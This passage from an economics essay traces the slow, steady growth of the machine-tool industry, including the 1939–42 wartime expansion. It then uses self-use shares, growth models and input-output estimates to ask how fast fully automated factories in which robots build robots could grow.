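Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply lowered earlier estimates of British industrial growth. Their 1992 figures are about 1.3% a year for 1760–80, 2% for 1780–1801 and 2.8% for 1801–31. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, who reconstructed British output back to 1270 in a 2015 book, also find a gradual rise, not the abrupt takeoff in the late eighteenth century that economic historians once believed in.

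This gradual rise is still an acceleration, since the doubling time fell from about 54 years to 25. But the growth rate didn't keep rising in Britain or the United States as machine tools improved. British industry grew at around 3% a year until the 1870s and more slowly after that. American manufacturing grew at about 5% a year in the decades after the Civil War, about 3.5% between 1899 and 1937, and 3.8% in Duke and Brand's period. It has hardly grown since 2007.

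The output of machine tools themselves has grown no faster over the long run. According to Census figures in *Metalworking Machinery, 1860–1920*, American firms made about $28 million of metalworking machinery in 1900, or about $1.1 billion in today's money, since consumer prices have risen nearly fortyfold. In 2025 the United States made 9% of the world's machine tools, according to *German machine tool industry leveling off* by VDW, the German builders' association. VDW puts Germany's share at 12% and its output at €9.4 billion, which implies about €78 billion for the world and €7 billion, or roughly $8 billion, for the United States. American output has therefore grown about sevenfold in 125 years, or 1.6% a year. This figure is rough, because consumer prices are a poor guide to machine prices and the two sources define the machinery differently.

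World machine tool output is €78 billion, less than 0.1% of the world economy. China makes 37% of it, and in 2025 it overtook Germany as the largest exporter for the first time. New orders for German builders were weak for three years, then recovered modestly at the start of 2026, according to VDW (2026).

Slumps like this are common. In the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Machine Tool Shipments Index for United States*, American shipments grew by an average of 3.1% a year from 1901 to 1913 but fell by 60% between 1907 and 1908. According to American Machinist's *60 years of challenge and change*, shipments of American metal-cutting machines fell by 66% from 1981 to 1983, during a deep recession with strong Japanese competition.

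Machine tools last a long time, which makes demand for them volatile. A factory with 100 machines that each last twenty years replaces about five a year. If it wants to expand by 5%, it orders ten. When it stops expanding, its orders fall by half, back to five, even though it is producing as much as ever.

### The expansion of 1939–42

In 1939 American machine-tool makers had few orders and fewer than 40,000 production workers. The fullest official record of the next few years is an article in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1943). It covers hours of work but not output. The last column below is the article's figure for the number of workers multiplied by its figure for weekly hours.

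| January | Production workers | Hours a week each | Total hours a week, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 30,800 | 38.1 | 1.2 |
| 1940 | 47,900 | 47.4 | 2.3 |
| 1941 | 69,600 | 50.4 | 3.5 |
| 1942 | 96,200 | 55.0 | 5.3 |
| 1943 | 122,600 | 52.5 | 6.4 |

Total hours worked peaked in December 1942 at 5.5 times their January 1939 level, doubling every 19 months on average. Employment had quadrupled and the working week was 39% longer. Hours nearly doubled in the first year, grew by about half in each of the next two and by 22% in the last, so the doubling time rose from under 13 months to about 42. The growth was many times faster than normal, but it was not explosive in the sense of accelerating.

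The value of output grew faster than hours. TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* put deliveries at $200 million in 1939 and $840 million in 1941. According to TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, the builders' association gave $775 million for 1941 and expected $1.5 billion for 1942, but the industry delivered about $1.3 billion that year. On these figures, the value of output doubled every 12 or 13 months. Hours understate the expansion because the Bureau left out the many subcontractors who made parts and even whole machines, while dollar values overstate it to the extent that prices rose.

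In December 1942 the War Production Board, the federal agency that directed industry, gave a higher figure, announcing that output was fifteen times the 1939 level, as Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942) reported. In the same announcement, the Board put unfilled orders at over a billion dollars, or nine months' work. That implies production of about $110 million a month, only about seven times the 1939 rate. Even so, the industry achieved in little more than three years growth that would take 66 years at 3% a year.

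Most of the first extra orders came from abroad. Exports normally took 20% to 25% of American machine tools, but early in the war TIME reported a best guess of close to half, with much of that going to aircraft plants and arsenals in France, Britain and Sweden. The American Army and Navy were buying too, and carmakers were retooling for their 1941 models. Later the American government's own war programme dominated demand. Builders had reached $100 million of tools a month by the attack on Pearl Harbor, and in 1942 the War Production Board asked for $166 million a month.

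Workers were available because about one American worker in six was unemployed in 1939, but hiring became harder as the war went on. In 1942 the industry hired about seven workers a month for every hundred it employed and lost nearly five, mostly because they quit. Over the year it had to hire about 85 people for every hundred on the payroll to gain 27. Its suppliers expanded similarly. Brown and Clark (1943), in *Earnings in the Manufacture of Industrial Machinery, 1942*, report that makers of machine-tool accessories tripled their staff and almost quadrupled their total hours worked.

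Most of the growth took place in existing factories. A group of 61 established firms employed 64% of the industry's workers in October 1939 and 67% in April 1943. According to the Bureau, running existing plants as hard as possible is the quickest way to raise production, since new plants are slow and expensive to build. This limits what the episode can show about the loop, because machines that had stood idle for much of the week went into nearly constant use, so output could rise well before the industry had equipped itself with many new machines.

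The industry was also small enough to grow without straining the rest of the economy. Machine-tool makers could quadruple their workforce because they needed only about 90,000 more people from a labour force of more than 50 million. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the whole country's output grew by 52% between 1939 and 1944, which was very fast but far less than sevenfold.

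Demand fell almost as soon as customers had their machines. By the spring of 1943 employment was declining and builders were converting their plants to make munitions. Output in 1944 was well under half of its 1942 peak. A history in the trade magazine *American Machinist* estimates that builders made more machine tools in 1940–43 than in the previous forty years. After the war the government sold off much of this equipment, so builders had to compete with machines they had made. Shortages returned with the Korean War, and the Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952) examined how these shortages were delaying military programmes.

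Machine tools could make more machine tools just as well in 1938 as in 1941, but in 1941 wartime governments wanted almost any number of them at once, and there were people free to do the work. Any account of this self-reinforcing growth has to explain why the industry usually took more than forty years to double its output when it could do so in about a year.

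## Why the loop gave steady growth

This section explains why machine-tool output usually grew by only one or two per cent a year, and why that rate didn't rise as the machines got better.

### How much of each saving comes back

Suppose builders find a way to make the same lathe with 2% less of everything, including labour, iron, power and machine time. The lathe now costs 2% less. Because builders use lathes to make lathes, the next one costs slightly less again, and the one after that slightly less still.

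The size of the extra saving depends on the self-use share, s, the fraction of the cost of making machine tools that goes on machine tools. Let a be the yearly rise in the industry's own productivity, and keep the prices of all its other inputs fixed. The direct saving is a. Machine tools that cost less by a reduce the cost of making machine tools by another s × a, which reduces it by a further s² × a, and so on:

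fall in cost = a + s·a + s²·a + … = a / (1 − s)

The table uses a = 2% and assumes continuous compounding.

| Self-use share, s | Fall in cost each year | Years for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 35 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 31 |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 17 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 3.5 |

When s is 0.1, the loop adds very little. It contributes as much as the engineers' own improvements only when s reaches 0.5, and it dominates only as s gets close to 1. Even then the growth rate is constant, because the loop multiplies the pace of improvement by a fixed number. Growth speeds up only if a or s rises.

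The formula gives the fall in cost relative to the industry's other inputs. In dollars, American machine tools became more expensive, because wages and material prices rose faster than productivity. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Manufacturing* implies that their prices rose about 2.1% a year from 1987 to 2017. Consumer prices rose about 2.6% a year, so machine tools became only about half a per cent a year cheaper relative to other goods.

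Output per worker in the industry rose about 1.1% a year over the same thirty years, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output per Worker for Manufacturing*. This is probably too high as an estimate of a, because builders bought a growing share of their parts and services from other firms. A firm that buys a spindle it used to make needs fewer workers for each lathe, even if its methods haven't improved. If we use 1.1% anyway, a self-use share of a tenth raises it to 1.2%.

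### Estimating the self-use share

The share was about a tenth in McDougall's sales records, and modern cost figures provide a check. Machine tools are mostly a capital cost for builders, who buy them and wear them out over many years. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Capital Share for Manufacturing* covers metalworking machinery, an industry that includes makers of dies and moulds. Capital made up 13.7% of the industry's costs in 2022 and between 11.6% and 17.8% from 2018 to 2022. These figures include buildings, land, stocks of materials and patents, so machine tools alone must account for less. In machinery manufacturing as a whole, capital's share was 15% to 21% between 2020 and 2024, according to the Bureau's *Machinery* series.

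This evidence is not quite conclusive, because another 50.7% of the costs in 2022 went on bought-in materials, parts and services, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Intermediate Inputs Share for Manufacturing*. Some of this money went to other machine-tool firms for parts, but the figures don't show how much.

Greenhouse gas emissions offer another check on the self-use share. Hertwich and Jiang (2025), in *The carbon footprint of machine tools and metal working machinery*, traced the emissions from making machinery in the United States in 2012. Wear on capital goods of all kinds accounted for 11% of the emissions from making machine tools, and materials for 53%. Emissions are only a rough guide to cost, since steel causes a lot of them and wages cause none, but the result is in the same range. It suggests that a self-use share of 0.1 is about right and that 0.2 is probably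 high.

Machine tools could also help make other machine tools indirectly. For example, they shape the rollers of steel mills, and machine tool builders buy the steel. Suppose builders spend 10% of their costs on machine tools and 20% on steel, and steelmakers spend 5% of theirs on machine tools. This indirect route adds 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, to the self-use share of 0.10. If a is 2%, costs then fall by 2.25% a year instead of 2.22%.

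The economists Anne Carter and Wassily Leontief did this kind of calculation for the whole American economy, using tables of what each industry bought from every other in 1958. In *The Position of Metalworking Industries in the Structure of an Industrializing Economy* (1969), they found that metalworking industries sold more than a fifth of their output to one another, much of it parts such as boat engines. These industries sold little to others for immediate use, but they had made more than 42% of the economy's stock of durable capital.

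A much larger loop therefore runs through capital goods of every kind, from lathes to lorries to office buildings. An economy uses these goods to produce more of them, and labour is the main input it can't produce this way. The self-use share of this larger loop is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third in rich countries. Putting s = 1/3 into the formula gives 1.5 × a, a real but fixed boost.

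### More machines for the same workers

Economists often describe production with the formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on capital. If α is a third, a 10% increase in machines raises output by a little over 3%.

A hypothetical workshop has 100 workers and 100 machines, and produces 100 units a year. One unit of output buys one machine. The workshop spends 20% of its output on new machines, and 5% of its machines wear out each year. Technology and the number of workers stay the same.

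| Machines | Output | New machines a year | Machines worn out a year | Growth in machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 15% |
| 200 | 126 | 25 | 10 | 8% |
| 400 | 159 | 32 | 20 | 3% |
| 800 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Growth starts at 15% a year and stops at 800 machines, when every new machine replaces a worn-out one. By then the workshop has eight times as many machines but only twice the output, because each worker has eight machines to look after. A workshop that reinvested 40% of its output would also stop growing, but at a higher level.

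Tom Davidson gives a modern example in a 2021 review of growth theory for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Giving people more and more laptops would make them more productive for a while, but eventually nobody would be left to use the extra ones.

Cost figures for American metalworking machinery give a realistic value for α. Subtracting capital and bought-in inputs from total cost leaves labour's share, about 36% in 2022. Capital's share of the industry's value added was about 28% that year, and ranged from 23% to 34% between 2018 and 2022. If those shares reflect how much each input contributes, doubling the industry's capital with the same workforce would have raised its output by only 17% to 27%.

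In this formula, output per worker can keep growing only if technology improves. When A rises by *a* per cent a year, machines per worker and output per worker both eventually grow at *a*/(1−α) per cent a year. This is the self-use formula with α in place of s. If *a* is 1.3 and α is a third, growth is about 2% a year, close to the growth of American income per head since 1870.

The formula assumes that α is constant, but builders have spent two centuries trying to make machines that need less attention. John Hall's self-stopping machines were an early step. Each such change eased the limit, but until the late twentieth century nearly every extra machine tool still needed extra labour to set it up, load it and repair it. Factories in which robots build robots would remove the limit.

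### What sets the pace of improvement

That leaves the question of what determines a. A common equation for the growth of technology is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

The left-hand side is the amount added to technology each year. R is research effort, such as the number of engineers working on better machines, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers add. It is usually below 1, since two teams may solve the same problem. The exponent φ determines how existing technology affects the next discovery. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, as an accurate screw helped a mechanic make a better one. It is negative if people find the easy improvements first and leave the hard ones.

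Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

If φ is below 1, the last term shrinks as technology advances, so a fixed number of engineers produces slower and slower growth. A growing number can make up for this. If R grows by n per cent a year, the growth rate of technology settles at

g = λ × n / (1 − φ)

With λ = 1, φ = −1 and research effort growing 4% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. If it grows faster than that for a while, A² grows faster than research effort and the rate falls back. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens and the rate recovers.

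This explains how a self-improving technology could grow steadily for so long without happening to be exactly at the threshold between speeding up and slowing down. Growth in the number of people working on it set the pace, and that growth came from outside the loop. The limited evidence on machine tools fits this account. In Thomson's figures, lathe patents grew no faster than the machinery workforce. Firms hired the additional engineers because customers were buying more machines, not because lathes had improved, and each engineer took years to train.

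If research effort grows in proportion to technology, so that R = c × A for some constant c, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). This is the formula g = k × A^b with b = λ + φ − 1. Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. With λ = 1 and φ = −1, each takes twice as long as the last. The machine-tool loop was never a test of this, because machine tools didn't do the research.

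Economists have found it hard to build a theory that gives a good reason for steady growth. Davidson reports that in most models that explain growth by forces within the economy, one parameter must have exactly the right value, and the smallest change to it sends growth towards infinity or zero. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that the account based on growing research effort explains the modern period. In a rival 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, new firms keep appearing and spread research money more thinly at exactly the rate that holds growth steady. Davidson doubts this model, partly because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and partly because it implies that a ban on new firms would make output infinite in a finite time.

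### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence that φ is below 1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They found that research effort rose substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while progress per researcher fell sharply. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

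Progress can accelerate even when ideas are getting harder to find, as the chip figures show. Doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year, and an eighteenfold rise in researchers over roughly four decades is about 7% a year. With λ = 1, the formula for g gives φ = 0.8. Because φ is below 1, ideas did get harder to find. But λ + φ is 1.8, which is above 1, so progress would have accelerated if research effort had grown as fast as the chips improved.

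More generally, λ + φ is above 1 whenever technology has grown steadily at a faster rate than research effort. Chip technology has done so by a wide margin, but technology in the economy as a whole has not. If the economy's research effort grew by 4% a year (a round figure) while its technology improved by 1.3%, λ + φ is below 1 for any positive λ, and about −1.1 if λ is 1.

The evidence from machine tools is mixed. The machinery workforce that Thomson counted grew about 4.5% a year. The industry's output per hour grew a little over 1% a year in the twentieth century, and cutting speed grew about 2.4% a year, both well below the workforce's growth rate. Accuracy improved about 5% a year, just above it. These series cover different periods, and a workforce is a poor measure of research, so the comparison shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure more clearly than it shows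 the true value of φ.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They found that American firms have been getting more patents for each unit of research spending, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has held fairly steady over four decades. But the growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined.

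Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by the growth they produce, while Fort and colleagues count patents. An industry can produce more patents per researcher while each one adds less to a product that is already very good. But if the link between patents and productivity has been steady, the slowdown must come partly from something other than invention, such as weaker demand or slower adoption.

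Researchers still dispute whether research has become less productive. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists three objections to the claim that it has: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or new technology may have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. It adds that other researchers have criticised these objections.

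### Weighing the explanations

Each of the five explanations so far for the slow, steady growth of machine tools accounts for a different part of the record.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Small self-use share | Why better machine tools did little to make the next ones cheaper | Why the industry's own productivity rose by only 1% or 2% a year |
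| Too few workers | Why wartime output rose alongside a huge hiring drive | Why output stayed low in the 1930s, when many people wanted work |
| Limited demand and investment | The slumps, the wartime surge and the industry's late start | Why demand itself grew slowly, and how fast accuracy improved |
| Harder ideas | The slower gains in cutting speed after 1929 | The sudden swings in output |
| Physical limits | Why the very highest accuracy is so expensive | Steady growth in the 1800s, when machines were nowhere near the limits |

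Demand best explains how many machines are built from year to year. Japanese machine tool output fell by 14.3% in 2024, when machine tools made up only 1.2% of the value of all the machinery Japan produced, according to *Size of the machinetool industry* (2025), from the Japanese builders' association, JMTBA. An industry that small grows only as fast as demand for its product. Replacement orders support it between expansions. Carter and Leontief estimated that about 60% of American spending on capital goods went on renewing or modernising existing equipment.

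Builders' own investment follows the same pattern. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Capital Input for Manufacturing* measures the capital that American makers of metalworking machinery use, as an index with 2017 set at 100. The index was 102.6 in 1987 and 97.3 in 2022, so the industry was using slightly less capital than it had 35 years earlier.

Over a longer period, demand is a weaker explanation, because it depends on how fast the whole economy grows, which in turn depends on the number of workers and the pace of new ideas. Demand also does little to explain why Maudslay's shop needed months to make an accurate screw. The self-use share explains why the loop added so little to whatever growth there was. Physical limits seem to have mattered least so far. Heat limited how fast a tool could cut, but new tool materials raised that limit several times, and the best lathes still have errors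 hundreds of atoms wide.

Some of these explanations could be separated by evidence that historians could probably collect:

- The Korean War brought another surge in orders for American machine tools, at a time when few people were out of work. If builders expanded much more slowly than in 1940–42, with a similar backlog of orders, the shortage of workers was the main brake.
- Records of how many engineers worked on machine-tool design in each decade would show whether progress per engineer fell. A few large builders may have kept them.
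- Industries with a higher self-use share should turn the same rise in their own productivity into a faster fall in costs. Makers of computers and chip-making equipment, which rely heavily on each other's products, would be a good place to look.

### Growth did speed up over the long run

The main objection to using machine tools as a precedent is that steady growth is recent. Over thousands of years, the world economy's growth rate has risen. Davidson notes that it took thousands of years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. At those three rates, the economy doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. Powered machine tools first spread during the Industrial Revolution, which was part of the second rise.

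In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman tests a common forecast against this history. The forecast is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries have less catching up left to do. His data start in 10,000 BCE, with an output of $1.6 billion at 1990 prices. That figure comes from multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of the bare minimum needed to live, so the early numbers are rough. He quotes two population historians who wrote that they had "not often" pulled their numbers out of the sky.

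Roodman's model lets the growth rate rise as the economy gets larger, and adds random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. It fits twelve thousand years of data well. Projected forward from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman interprets this as a sign that the model stops working somewhere before that point, and that economic growth is less stable than it looks.

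In a simple version of his argument, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, each input grows by the amount of output. Growth accelerates because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, since any number of factories can use the same idea at once.

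| Generation | Output if technology stays fixed | Output if technology grows too |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation, so growth is steady. When the economy also reinvests in technology, each generation multiplies output by more than the last. Robert Solow's model of the 1950s, the starting point for most later work, avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. It therefore assumes steady growth rather than explaining it. In a later version, Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, and the explosive growth turned into a collapse.

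The model fits poorly in the period that matters for machine tools. Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in 95% of the model's simulated histories. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, so growth in the nineteenth century was faster than even an accelerating trend would suggest. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

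### Why the acceleration stopped

Income per head in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, and Davidson finds no sign that this growth is speeding up. Over that time, factories gained electric motors, high-speed steel, numerical control and robots. If better tools for making tools were enough to raise the growth rate, it should have risen during this period.

Davidson argues that the acceleration and the steady period have the same explanation. For most of history, better ideas produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they became better off. Extra output then made people richer instead of increasing the population, and research effort stopped rising automatically with technology.

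In the ideas equation, whether population responds to output can determine whether growth accelerates. Suppose that twice as good a technology lets a farming economy support four times as many people, with one doubling from better methods and another because the extra people also work the land. Research effort then rises with the square of technology, and growth accelerates if 2λ + φ is above 1, as it is when λ = 1 and φ = −0.5. Once population stops responding to output, the same values give steady growth at two-thirds of the rate at which research effort grows, so growth can stop accelerating even if ideas are no harder to find than before.

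The economist Michael Kremer found some independent support for the link between population and ideas. He compared five regions that were cut off from one another for thousands of years, and their order by level of technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a very small sample. Most economists who write about the very long run prefer an account in which growth changed once, around the Industrial Revolution, instead of rising gradually. Roodman's surprise at the 1820 figure fits their view.

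Davidson also considers whether growth stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find, rather than because families became smaller. He thinks this less likely, because in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas as hard to find as they have been. Those models might be wrong, and he accepts that it is reasonable to be unsure. A 2020s post on the Progress Forum, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, puts more weight on people getting better at finding ideas, and treats the slower growth of the last fifty years as an aberration in a long acceleration.

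Most machine tools were built, and nearly all of the industry's growth happened, after the link between output and population had weakened in rich countries. British industry had already sped up by 1831, when Maudslay's pupils were only starting their own firms. The history of machine tools therefore falls almost entirely in the period of steady growth, so it can't show what a loop does when its own output supplies the researchers.

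The record of steady growth is also short, and Davidson argues that 120 years is too little to rule out another rise in the growth rate. He thinks growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. In the largest expert survey he found, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year to 2100, although the survey didn't mention advanced AI or the longer history of growth.

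He also considers stagnation highly plausible. In the account that best explains steady growth, that growth depends on research effort growing steadily, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow greatly this century. With λ = 1 and φ = −1, if the growth of research effort fell from 4% to 1% a year, the growth of technology would eventually fall from 2% to 0.5%.

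## Factories in which robots build robots

For two centuries, machine-tool builders could make more lathes, but they still needed people to run them. If robots could do all the work in a factory, including building more robots, output could grow without waiting for people to grow up, train and take the job. An industrial explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in physical output that begins once machines can build and run factories without human labour. Nobody has built such a factory, so people estimate how fast it could grow by starting from today's factories and assuming that robots do the workers' jobs.

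### What changes when machines supply the labour

In the hypothetical workshop described earlier, where building each machine used one unit of output, growth stopped because the same 100 workers had to look after more and more machines.

Now suppose the workshop can buy a robot that does one worker's job for half a unit. A machine and its robot cost 1.5 units together and produce one unit a year, so each unit of capital produces 0.67 units a year. Call this figure A, the share of output reinvested σ, and the share of capital that wears out each year δ. (The equation for new ideas used A and δ for other things.) Then

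growth rate of capital = σA − δ

With the same reinvestment and wear as before (σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05), capital grows by 0.2 × 0.67 − 0.05, or 8.3% a year.

| Machines | Growth with 100 human workers | Growth with a robot for each machine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 8% | 8.3% |
| 400 | 3% | 8.3% |
| 800 | 0% | 8.3% |

A workshop with human workers grows faster at first than one with robot workers because it doesn't have to buy its workers. But the robot workshop keeps growing at the same rate, because each new machine comes with a robot to run it, so doubling the capital doubles the output.

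When the human workshop raised its reinvestment from 20% to 40%, it still stopped growing, though at a larger size. The same increase would raise the robot workshop's growth rate from 8.3% a year to 21.7%. At 80% reinvestment, it would grow 48% a year and double in less than two years.

### Fast growth and accelerating growth

The growth rate σA − δ rises only if σ, A or δ changes. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic theory revised in 2025, use the same equation for an economy in which machines can replace people in making capital goods. In their simplest version, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth is exponential if A stays fixed, but the growth rate rises if A does. Their example is robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

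With half its output reinvested, the robot workshop grows 28% a year as long as its methods stay the same. If A also improves by 5% a year, growth reaches 49% a year after ten years and 83% after twenty. A robot factory that never improved would therefore grow explosively, in the sense of many times faster than a modern economy, but its growth rate would not rise.

Trammell and Korinek separate machines that make more machines from machines that do research. They are more confident about the effects of the first, finding that full automation of production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating research alone depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the notation used earlier, automated research can sustain its own growth without population growth only if λ/(1 − φ) is at least 1. They take a value of about a third for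 the whole economy from Bloom and colleagues. At that value, automating research raises long-run growth in technology from a third of the workforce's growth rate to a half, a modest gain. They put the ratio at about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for software, so research confined to those fields could keep accelerating.

Growth can also accelerate when machines do much, but not all, of the work in production and research. Let α be capital's exponent in production and ξ its exponent in research. Trammell and Korinek show that growth accelerates if ξ/(1 − α) is greater than 1 − φ. Suppose 1 − φ is 3, which matches the economy-wide estimate if λ is 1. If both exponents are a third, the left-hand side is 0.5, far too low. If α is 0.8 and ξ is 0.7, it is 3.5, and growth accelerates. The feedback from technology to output to capital and back to technology already existed, but it was too weak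 to make growth accelerate while people did most of the work.

They also argue that robots don't need to be cheap, because if anyone can build a machine that does all human work, whatever its price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying.

### Payback time and the von Neumann growth rate

A real economy has thousands of kinds of capital, and it can't grow faster than it can produce the slowest essential ones. Payback time measures this speed for each kind, as the time a stock of it needs to produce enough to replace itself, with all the inputs it draws on.

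In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to combine all the kinds of capital into one number. QuantEcon's lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes an economy as a list of activities, each of which uses up some goods in one period and produces others in the next. Together, the activities can use no more of any good than the economy made the period before. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which every activity can expand together under that rule, if people reinvest everything and their methods stay fixed.

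An invented economy illustrates how this works. It has two kinds of capital, neither of which wears out: machines, which come with robots to run them, and power stations.

| To build, each year | Machines needed | Power stations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machines | 10 | 30 |
| 100 power stations | 60 | 80 |

Ten machines can build 100 machines a year, so they replace themselves in a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Eighty power stations can supply the energy to build 100 more in a year, so they take 0.8 years to generate the energy for their own replacement. With unlimited power, the number of machines could grow at a rate of 1,000% a year (1 divided by 0.1). With unlimited machines, the number of power stations could grow at 125% a year.

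The economy as a whole grows more slowly than either, because each kind of capital has to help build the other. Its fastest balanced growth comes with two machines for every three power stations. Suppose it has 200 machines and 300 power stations. Building another 200 machines a year takes 20 machines and 60 power stations, and building another 300 power stations a year takes the remaining 180 machines and 240 power stations. Both stocks therefore grow at a rate of 1 a year. New capital starts work immediately, so growth compounds continuously. At a rate of r a year, the economy doubles in 0.69/r years, which here is about eight months.

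Suppose engineers halve the number of machines needed to make machines. Machines could then replace themselves in under three weeks, but the economy's growth rate would rise only from 1 to 1.01. Halving the number of power stations needed to power the construction of new ones would instead raise the rate to 1.43. Even a large improvement in making machines barely raises growth when something else takes much longer to reproduce.

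### An estimate from American industrial statistics

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does this calculation for the whole American economy. Damon Binder works at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. His technical study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, sets out the method. He starts with the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries bought from the others. He then adds data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, how fast they wear out, and how many hours plants run.

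The tables are of a type that Leontief developed in the 1930s. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief used such tables to forecast American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That is a good result, but the forecast looked only five years ahead, and people still ran the economy.

The main assumptions are:

- Robots and computers do all the work that people do now, and production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.
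- Owners reinvest everything, and the economy doesn't trade with others.
- Plants run day and night with breaks for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency.
- A robot body costs $30,000, and a computer doing 10^15 operations a second can match a human brain.

| Case, with plants running day and night | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace labour (central case) | 0.79 | 10–11 months |
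| The same, with robots and computing ten times as costly | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Central case, with costlier mining and energy and building delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with part of the output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months |

At a growth rate of 0.79, output multiplies by 2.2 in a year. If plants kept their current hours, the central rate would be 0.56 and output would double every 15 months. Binder finds similar rates for other rich countries.

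Robots slow economic growth so little because they are cheap compared with the work they do. At $30 an hour, a robot that works almost all the time does about $260,000 of work a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. In his essay, Binder says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly. His table doesn't quite support this, because the rate falls by about 40%, though the economy would still double in a year and a half.

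According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5% in the fastest-growing economy, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robot-making would account for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%.

Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder attributes this to the limited supply of labour, since there is little point in building factories that nobody can staff. He calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services going to people.

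Production tables can't show whether owners would reinvest that much, because that depends on people's decisions. Binder argues that competition would force them to. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years. This argument is persuasive for countries in an arms race but weaker for ordinary firms, which gain nothing from more factories unless someone wants what they make. In the 1930s, for example, machine-tool builders could have expanded but had no reason to.

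The economy also couldn't reach these rates immediately, because it has too many shops and offices and too few steelworks and machine builders. Binder simulated the change with a simpler model of 71 industries and found that total output would take several years to double. Electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two, while the number of robots grew from almost none to tens of millions. He lists machine tools among the initial shortages.

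### Why a one-month payback fits two centuries of slow growth

The same tables give a payback time for each industry. The figures below come from a version of Binder's model that also leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, which raises the growth rate of the whole economy from 0.79 to 1.15. In the last column, electricity from solar panels replaces fossil fuels.

| Industry | Payback time today, years | Payback time with solar power, years |
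|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.566 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Energy takes the longest to pay back in both columns, followed by machine tools. With solar power, energy takes so long to pay back that the whole economy's growth rate falls to 0.48. If energy cost nothing, the growth rate in the fossil-fuel case would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5, and machine tools and steel would be among the main limits on growth.

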